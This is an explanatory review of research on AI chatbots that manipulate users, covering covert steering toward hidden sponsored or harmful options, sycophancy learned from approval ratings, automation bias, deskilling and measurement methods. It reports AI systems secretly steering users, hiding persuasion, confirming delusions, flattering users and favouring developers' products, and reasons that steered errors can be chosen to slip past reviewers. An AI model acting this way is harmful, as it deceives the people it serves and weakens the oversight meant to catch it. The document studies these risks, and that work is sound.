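Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, did include a neutral chatbot. They randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o. The neutral assistant was instructed to help the user. The second earned 100 points if the user came to prefer a hidden target option, and nothing if the user preferred the option that was best for them. The third had the same incentive and a list of established manipulation tactics.

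Each financial decision offered one good product and three bad ones. For example, someone choosing a fitness tracker could pick one that suited the stated needs, one that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, or one that looked cheap but required a subscription. The emotional decisions concerned low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend, and criticism at work. Their bad options were avoiding the problem, venting, and blaming oneself. People rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

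| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option: financial | Moved to a harmful option: emotional | Moved to the best option: financial | Moved to the best option: emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden target | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden target and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden target. The gap is therefore about 26 or 33 percentage points, depending on which figures are right. It is large either way, and the list of tactics did not widen it. The study by Akbulut and colleagues is consistent with this, so an operator probably doesn't need expertise in psychology to steer people.

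Everyone talked to a chatbot, so conversation alone can't explain this gap. But the neutral assistant was meant to help, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Participants also chose among unbranded products for a made-up user, so they had little to lose and little knowledge of their own to draw on.

Most people didn't notice that the assistant was working against them. In the financial decisions, 86.8% found the assistant helpful when it had only a hidden target, compared with 97.5% for the neutral assistant. When people described the conversation in their own words, 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive. That rose to 28.9% when the assistant also had the list of tactics, so the tactics may have made the steering easier to spot without making it more effective.

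### Sponsored recommendations

The clearest evidence on commercial steering comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book to receive after the experiment, and secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The last column of the table shows how accurately participants could name the promoted books afterwards. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

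| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

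Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Compared with the search page, the persuasive chatbot led about half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book to choose a sponsored one instead (38.8 of 77.6 percentage points). This shift came mainly from the instruction to persuade, since moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself.

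Warnings and labels did little to protect people. They lowered the share who picked a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance, since the published standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to no fall. Hiding the persuasion made the chatbot less effective, but the share who picked a sponsored book was still 18 points higher than with the search page, and fewer than 15% of people reported noticing any bias.

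The readers had little at stake. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book, about two-thirds took the dollar. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. People were about as likely to keep a book the chatbot had pushed as one they had found by searching, and learning about the sponsorship lowered the share who kept it by only about five percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can redirect purchases, but it does not show that a chatbot can sell people something bad for them.

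Users can sometimes get around an operator's instruction easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models instructed to favour sponsored products and found that users could defeat the recommendations with a short request for a table. A table may help because it puts the products' prices and features side by side.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and in tools for doctors

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ad service, which was available in 89 countries. At the end of August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI says this revenue supports the free version of ChatGPT. It amounts to less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users,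 so OpenAI could try to earn much more from each of them.

In *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, Osmundson (2026) describes an ad system in which a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and advertisers then compete in an auction. OpenAI is also giving advertisers better ways to measure what their ads achieve, according to *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads, and OpenAI says that ads stay separate from ChatGPT's answers and don't influence them.

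OpenAI therefore has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from companies whose products its users ask about. This gives OpenAI a motive to let ads affect ChatGPT's answers, but isn't evidence that it does. If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT is closer to Salvi and colleagues' neutral chatbot, where sponsored placement had a small effect, than to their persuasive one. Ads matched to a conversation may still work better than promoting books at random, as the researchers did. Outside researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions before and after a company starts advertising and check whether the answers become more favourable to its products.

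The same conflict exists in tools for professionals. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' clinical questions with references to medical research, is free to American doctors and has relied mainly on advertising for its income. Drug companies want to reach doctors who are about to choose a treatment. The patient doesn't see the ad and may not know that the doctor did. Unlike medical journals, which have long carried drug advertising, OpenEvidence can answer questions about a particular patient.

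Here too, the business model is evidence of a motive but not of any effect on the answers. The e-book experiment can't show how much biased answers would influence doctors, because doctors know far more about drugs than readers know about unfamiliar books. To find out, researchers would need to vary which drug a medical AI favours and record what doctors prescribe to simulated patients.

### How training for approval produces flattery

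An AI can also serve its users badly because it learned from their approval. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a *preference model*, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to be sycophantic.

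Even a slight preference can become a strong habit. Suppose that people choose a flattering answer over a frank one 55% of the time. In the usual formula, the difference between the two answers' scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. A common training method, carried through fully, multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by

*e*^(0.20/β),

where β sets how strongly the method holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot used to give the flattering answer half the time, it now gives it 88% of the time. These values are invented, but they show why small biases in people's ratings matter.

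Real preference models may do better than this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the AI to confirm a doubtful belief or make a personal decision for the user, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change the share of harmful answers.

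### What flattery does to people's judgement

Sycophancy is common in the models people use. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The study also used 2,000 posts chosen from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer of every chosen post was in the wrong, but the models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of these cases.

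In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues tested how such answers affect users. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic AI, which approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do, or one that didn't flatter them.

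People who talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship, by about half a point. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. It made no significant difference whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, or whether people thought a human or an AI had written it.

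The experiments compared two kinds of AI, so they don't show whether people would have judged better with no AI. Some of the gap may come from the less flattering AI making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they were willing to do, but didn't check whether they apologised.

People preferred the sycophantic AI despite its effect on them. In the 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that people rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This preference gives companies a commercial reason to keep their models agreeable, even if they sell no advertising. It also means the patient with chest pain may trust an answer most when it agrees with what she already believed.

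### What happens in ordinary conversations

In most of these experiments, the AI had a hidden goal or a sycophantic manner. Sharma and colleagues instead studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment*, their term for a conversation leading someone to hold false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act in ways they wouldn't have chosen. Transcripts rarely show what someone values or does afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone.

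Severe cases were rare. According to a summary by Anthropic, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. The figures were one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70 for each type. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% on health, but in fewer than 1% on software development.

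Conversations with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs were rare in this study, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs through sycophancy, and it rarely made things up. In the worst cases, people said they were being followed or had a divine mission, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". People also asked whether their partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a firm verdict based on one side of the story. Others sent messages Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

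Anthropic stresses that these users were "not being passively manipulated", because they asked Claude to decide for them and rarely objected to its answers. This fits the data, but the study wasn't designed to find hidden aims. A covert recommendation would look like ordinary advice in a transcript, and someone who had followed it would have no reason to complain. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about sycophancy and dependence but little about commercial steering.

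In simulated conversations from Akbulut and colleagues' study, manipulative tactics appeared in 22.3% of the model's replies when it had a hidden goal and 1.9% in a control condition without one. The 1.9% figure is the best hint of how often an AI manipulates people without a hidden goal. But the model used more manipulation with simulated users than with real people, and the conversations were all about public policy, so the rate in everyday use could be quite different.

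Sharma and colleagues' rates are also rough. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test, because a rating of "moderate" passes when the human chose "severe". The study also covers only one company's product. Each conversation was analysed separately, so the study can't show someone handing over more and more decisions over several months.

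Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, potentially harmful ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The AI, the people who leave ratings, or what those people are willing to discuss may have changed, and the researchers couldn't separate these causes.

Users gave these conversations more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, which they often said they regretted, but stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that learns from such ratings will therefore find out about messages people regret sending, but not about false beliefs they still hold.

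## Whether people who lose skill become easier to mislead

Deskilling may make people easier to manipulate. A doctor, for example, needs skill to notice that an AI has recommended the wrong drug. If relying on AI weakens that skill, the doctor will miss more bad recommendations, whether they are honest mistakes or attempts to sell something.

Several experiments have found that professionals follow wrong advice from machines, and that novices do so more often than experts. Whether AI weakens established skills is less certain, because the colonoscopy studies conflict. To test the whole argument, researchers would have to let people's skill decline and then give them bad advice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close, but its AI gave only good advice.

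### Professionals who follow wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Beside each image they saw a suggested rating. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

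| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the least and most experienced radiologists did about equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got most of these cases wrong. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, which could make each one more dangerous because people may stop looking for errors they rarely see.

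Language models also explain their answers, which could expose a mistake or make it more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

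Doctors who had the correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who had the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted gap of 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because the flawed set had errors in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

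A trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote much the same clinical notes as doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't just copying the chatbot's assessments. However, the comparison did not separately examine cases where the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot mostly agreed with what doctors would have concluded anyway, the notes would look alike even if some doctors had copied it.

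### Experts, novices and people who have lost a skill

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also found that bad advice did more harm to people with less skill. Students and professionals interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's verdict and a heat map of the areas it was based on. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 percentage points among students and 13.4 among all participants. Wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points among students, twice the drop of 4.8 points among all participants.

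*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI answers more often than specialists do. It also reports that people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to check independently. If so, losing skill should make people defer more, because answers they could once check easily become hard to check.

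But someone who has lost a skill differs from a novice. A doctor with twenty years' experience may remember which mistakes are dangerous even after getting worse at diagnosis. The airline pilots described earlier noticed that an altimeter was lagging, though some then failed to check the other one. On the other hand, experienced people may keep their old confidence after their skill declines, and so ask for less help than a novice would. Comparisons between experts and novices can't show which effect is larger.

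### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people keep thinking about the result. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

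In the main experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

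People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Chatbot users were also more confident than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure is too high as a measure of how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points on puzzles where the chatbot was set to give wrong answers, and people consulted it on 53% of these. If the whole fall came from those consultations, bad advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one in about 27% of them. This assumes that people who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as those working alone.

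Shaw and Nave also tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% for people without rewards or feedback. But they also did better without AI, solving 64.2% of puzzles compared with 42.4%. When the chatbot was wrong, these figures fell to 45.5% and 30.7%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the motivated group and 12 in the other, so there is no sign that motivation reduced the total harm. These differences are imprecise because each person did only one puzzle without AI.

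In the three experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were harder to mislead, and people who trusted AI more were easier to mislead. This supports the claim that checking advice takes ability. But each person took part in only one session, so the experiments can't show whether using AI had already weakened anyone's ability.

People who can't check an answer can still protect themselves by admitting uncertainty and asking someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to admit uncertainty when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

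### A month of spotting fake news

Rani and colleagues tested 67 people in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the AI, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline came from failing to spot fakes.

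Since fake news is an attempt to mislead, the result suggests that using AI could make people easier to fool once the AI is gone. But a lasting loss of skill should also have made them clearly worse at the start of each session, and their accuracy there fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness may have caused the larger fall. They also had no comparison group that judged the news without the AI, so people may have done worse because they lost interest over the month.

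In a full test, researchers would randomly assign professionals to work with or without AI for several months, measure their unaided skill, and then give both groups advice containing the same planted errors.

### How many errors get through

The harm from weaker checking depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it errs in a share *e* of cases and the person checking catches a share *c* of the errors, the share of all cases in which an error gets through is

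*e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose the AI errs in 5% of cases and a doctor catches 60% of the errors. Errors get through in 2% of cases. If the doctor's skill declines and the catch rate falls to 30%, errors get through in 3.5% of cases. But if the AI also improves and errs in only 2% of cases, errors get through in 1.4%, so patients are safer than they were at the start. In this example, any AI error rate below about 2.9% makes up for the doctor's decline.

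This is a good reason not to worry about every loss of checking skill. It holds for accidental errors, which developers try to reduce and which nobody selects for being hard for a doctor to spot.

### Errors chosen to pass the check

Better AI doesn't offer the same protection against deliberate steering. The company that controls the AI decides how often to steer users, so steering won't necessarily become rarer as the model improves. The company can also choose the kinds of bad advice that people are least likely to catch.

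Suppose the doctor's 60% catch rate averages two kinds of error that are equally common among accidents. The doctor catches 90% of obvious errors, such as a dangerous dose, and 30% of subtle ones, such as a slightly less suitable drug. An AI that steers the doctor using only subtle errors gets 70% of them through, compared with 40% of accidental errors. If the doctor's skill declines until they catch no subtle errors, every attempt succeeds. A more capable AI may also be better at predicting what the doctor will miss.

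An AI may be able to steer people without making an error. If two drugs are equally suitable and the AI always recommends the more expensive one, a doctor who only looks for mistakes will approve it every time. To notice the pattern, the doctor has to consider what they would have prescribed without the AI. A doctor who no longer makes that judgement has nothing to compare the recommendation with. In the experiments on covert steering described earlier, most people did not notice that the assistant was working against them.

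An AI can also gain people's trust before steering them. Shaoshan Liu (2026) reanalysed a chess experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. The advice in the experiment suddenly went from 80% right to 20% right after 20 trials. People chose a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five, and only 32.8% in the five after that. The moves they chose before seeing the advice hardly got worse, so they could still play about as well as before but kept deferring to the AI. Most of the advice after the change was wrong, and a company that steered people only occasionally would give them much less reason to become suspicious.

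### When review loosens in stages

In 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI handles some prescriptions and doctors' review loosens in stages. Suppose that in a scheme like this, doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and later check only a sample.

The early reviews are useful only if the reviewers can recognise a bad prescription. If the AI errs for 5% of patients, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would find three on average among the first 100 patients, with about a 5% chance of finding none. A reviewer who catches 30% would find one or two on average, with a 22% chance of finding none. The AI would therefore look safer to the weaker reviewer when the checks are about to be loosened.

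Skill matters in the last stage too. If doctors reviewed a sample of one in ten prescriptions, the better reviewer would find 6% of all errors and the weaker one 3%. Either could still discover a frequent problem over time, but a rare or subtle one might go unnoticed for months.

Reviewers who still prescribe for their own patients can keep up their skills. If AI took over most prescribing in a field, fewer doctors would get that practice, and good reviewers would become harder to find.

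### When experts ignore good advice

Skill can also make people too sure of themselves. Shaoshan Liu compared results from 223 dermatology professionals and 244 non-experts who judged art. Everyone answered, saw an AI's advice and answered again. Misleading advice lowered the professionals' accuracy by 7.1 percentage points and the non-experts' by 17.2. But when the professionals started with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, they switched to it only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The tasks were different, so expertise may not explain the gap. Still, the professionals seem to have resisted bad advice partly because they were generally reluctant to change their minds.

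That reluctance can cancel out the benefit of skilled checking. In the earlier example, the skilled doctor let errors through in 2% of cases. If the doctor also wrongly overrules the AI in 2% of the cases where it is right, that adds errors in another 1.9% of all cases, for a total of 3.9%. A less skilled doctor who catches only 30% of the AI's errors but never overrules a correct answer does slightly better, with errors in 3.5% of cases. Margondai and colleagues note that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone. This supports deferring to an accurate AI, but it assumes that the AI is trying to give the best answer.

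AI can also protect people from bad human advisers. A patient who asks AI for a second opinion on her doctor's prescription loses no skill, because she never had a doctor's training.

### Advice from several AIs

If people can no longer check an AI themselves, other AIs might check it for them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult a ChatGPT recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy, based on the judgments of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test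 the benchmark information and the traffic light separately, so the benchmark information may explain some of the improvement.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use advice from several AIs at once. They had 348 people in Japan predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. People made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

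People were more accurate with three AIs than with one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, following the majority would have given 78% accuracy with three AIs and 84% with five. People gained less, partly because the AIs had learned from the same data and probably made many of the same mistakes.

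Agreement among the AIs was persuasive even when they were all wrong. The table shows how often people kept a correct answer after at least two of three AIs had advised against it.

| Task | All three AIs were wrong | Two were wrong and one was right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to trust their own correct judgement. This is useful if the AIs are independent, but Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could create an "artificial majority" by running many copies of an AI that all push the same answer. A patient who consults three health apps may not know that all three use the same model.

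Independent AIs will sometimes disagree, and someone then has to decide which is right. When a panel of five AIs split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy in any of three tasks, and their confidence fell in two. Disagreement among AIs can show a doctor that an answer is doubtful, but the doctor may still need diagnostic skill to resolve it.

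## How both effects are measured

To find out whether losing a skill makes people easier to manipulate, researchers have to measure both deskilling and manipulation, and both are hard to measure. If a doctor finds fewer growths this year, the reason may be lost skill or different patients. Similarly, a patient who buys the drug an AI recommended may have been manipulated or well advised.

### The comparison that defines a loss

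The skill loss caused by AI is the difference between how well someone works without AI after using it and how well they would work at that same point if they had never used it. Researchers can't observe both, so they estimate the second from other people's performance or the person's own past performance.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this gap the *skilling effect*:

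skilling effect = result without AI after using it on every earlier case − result without AI after never using it.

A negative value means deskilling, and a positive one means that people learned from the AI. Invented accuracy figures show how it differs from the effects that trials usually report:

| Earlier cases | This case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 80% |
| Without AI | With AI | 88% |
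| With AI | With AI | 84% |
| With AI | Without AI | 74% |

AI adds eight points the first time a doctor uses it. Habits such as trusting it too much then take away four. A hospital that compared regular users with doctors who never had AI would find a gain of four points but miss the skilling effect, which is a loss of six.

Many trials switch the AI on and off for the same doctor. If these doctors behaved like regular users, such a trial would compare 84% with 74% and measure a gain of ten points instead of four. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this design is biased whenever results steadily rise or fall with earlier exposure. Budzyń and colleagues suspected this kind of problem in the colonoscopy trials.

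Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning people to have AI throughout, never have it, start using it on different dates, or lose it on different dates. On each date, researchers compare people who have just lost the AI with people who have not yet had it. A seasonal change in the patients would affect both groups equally. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice they reviewed, only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

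### What each kind of study can show

Before-and-after studies can follow experienced people doing real work, often using records that already exist. But because the comparison is with the past, any other change over the same period can look like an effect of AI. Data from clinics that never adopted the AI would help to reveal such changes.

Randomised withdrawal tests solve that problem, but most are short and test a task very similar to the one people have just practised. Li and colleagues deliberately made the two tasks similar. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a trial with a longer gap, in which 120 students took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than the others.

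Outages let researchers observe how people work without AI when they aren't expecting a test. The largest was in April 2023, when Italy temporarily lost access to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied programmers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), they found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' output. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also reports.

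This is weak evidence about deskilling, because ChatGPT had existed for only about five months. The comparison is also unsuitable, because output just before and just after a ban shows only how much the AI was helping or hindering. To show a change in skill, researchers would have to compare output during the ban with output before people ever used AI, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with the support agents.

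Surveys can cover many professions quickly, but they record what people believe about themselves. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. These workers may be losing the habit of checking, or they may use AI mainly for tasks that need little checking.

Usage logs record what millions of people did, but they may not show whether a user is an expert saving time or a novice who could not do the task at all, since both may send the same request and get the same answer. Logs are much more useful when the same system also tests its users. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their scores fell on supervised tests but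 rose on unsupervised ones. The students were not assigned to use AI, so the change could have another cause, but few other causes would move the two scores in opposite directions.

### Ability, effort and surprise

Even a perfect comparison group doesn't show why people do worse without AI. They may have lost the ability, stopped trying, or been disrupted by losing a tool in the middle of a task. The skilling effect combines all three because it is measured on the first case after the AI is removed.

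Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems, which catches people who give up openly but not those who enter a careless answer. To make the surprise more equal, they also took a sidebar away from the control group, but in the reading experiment it contained only general tips for taking tests. Losing those tips is a much smaller shock than losing an AI that answers every question, so this probably removed only part of the difference in surprise.

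Better tests would separate the three causes by what each should respond to. Surprise should fade after a few unaided cases or with a warning. If researchers pay a random half of the participants for correct answers, lost effort should return in that half. Lost ability should persist despite these measures and recover only with practice or teaching.

Researchers could test how well doctors spot growths during colonoscopy by showing them all the same recorded examinations, with known growths, at the same speed. Differences between patients and hurrying by doctors would then not affect the results. Doctors might concentrate harder than usual because they knew they were being tested, so a result as good as before would show that they still had the skill, but not that they always used it.

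### How large a study has to be

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in the Polish study. The number of examinations they need in each period is about

*n* = 7.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the average of the two rates (0.254) and *d* is the difference between them (0.06). The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.379 / 0.0036, or about 825 examinations per period.

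The Polish study had 795 examinations in one period and 648 in the other, which by the same reasoning gave it roughly a 75% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall half as large would take about 3,400 examinations per period. Adding a comparison group without AI also raises the number needed, because the change in that group is uncertain too. To detect the full fall with a comparison group, researchers would need about 1,650 examinations per group in each period, or 6,600 in total instead of 1,650.

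All these figures assume that every doctor changes by the same amount. If some lose a lot of skill and others none, the result depends on which doctors take part. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the doctors' true changes and *k* the number of doctors, each doing an equal share of the examinations. The formula becomes

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) / (*d*²/7.84 − *s*²/*k*).

If *s* is six percentage points, about two-thirds of doctors change by somewhere between zero and a fall of 12 points. This value is a guess, but it shows how much the number of doctors matters:

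| Doctors | Examinations needed per period |
|---|---|
| 100 | 900 |
| 40 | 1,030 |
| 19 | 1,410 |
| 10 | 3,820 |
| 7 | No number is enough |

Adding more examinations to a study of seven doctors only makes the measurements of those seven more precise. The Norwegian study had six experienced doctors, so it provided a good deal of evidence about them but much less about doctors in general.

### Manipulative attempts and their effects

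Researchers need to measure propensity (how often an AI tries to manipulate) separately from efficacy (how often it succeeds), because a model that tries more often may still change fewer decisions. Suppose one model uses manipulative tactics in 30% of conversations and changes the person's decision in 2% of those. Another uses them in 5% of conversations and changes the decision in 20% of those. The first changes six decisions per thousand conversations and the second changes ten, although counting only attempts would make the first look six times worse. In the DeepMind study, too, instructing the model to manipulate produced far more manipulative tactics but changed few additional minds.

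Both measures also have limitations. An AI that always describes one drug's merits first may steer patients without using any tactic on a researcher's list. Efficacy measures usually include honest influence, since a participant may have changed their mind because of a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy."

In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute lists five methods, from cheapest to most expensive. Researchers can check whether a model refuses to manipulate, have it talk to simulated users, ask experts to provoke bad behaviour, monitor real conversations, or run randomised trials with people. The first two are the most common because developers can repeat them for every new model.

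### DarkBench and hidden sales goals

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of bad behaviour. Three AI judges labelled each reply, and people labelled a sample of 1,680 replies to check the judges' labels. The last column gives the range of agreement between the AI judges and people, measured by *kappa*, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

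| Behaviour | Share of replies | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text the user wanted rephrased | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| Encouraging the user to see it as a friend | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Producing harmful content | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Presenting itself as human-like | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Favouring its developer's products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

The overall average of 48% includes harmful content that a user has to ask for, such as an essay in favour of starvation diets, so it is not a rate of manipulation. The prompts were also meant to bring out bad behaviour, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

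DarkBench's sycophancy prompts mostly tested whether the model agreed with a conspiracy theory or pseudoscience. A model can reject flat-Earth claims and still tell users they were right in a quarrel, so the 13% rate doesn't conflict with the much higher rates that Cheng and colleagues found. DarkBench tested single replies without the hidden instructions that a business might add, so it can't detect the kind of steering that would worry the patient with chest pain.

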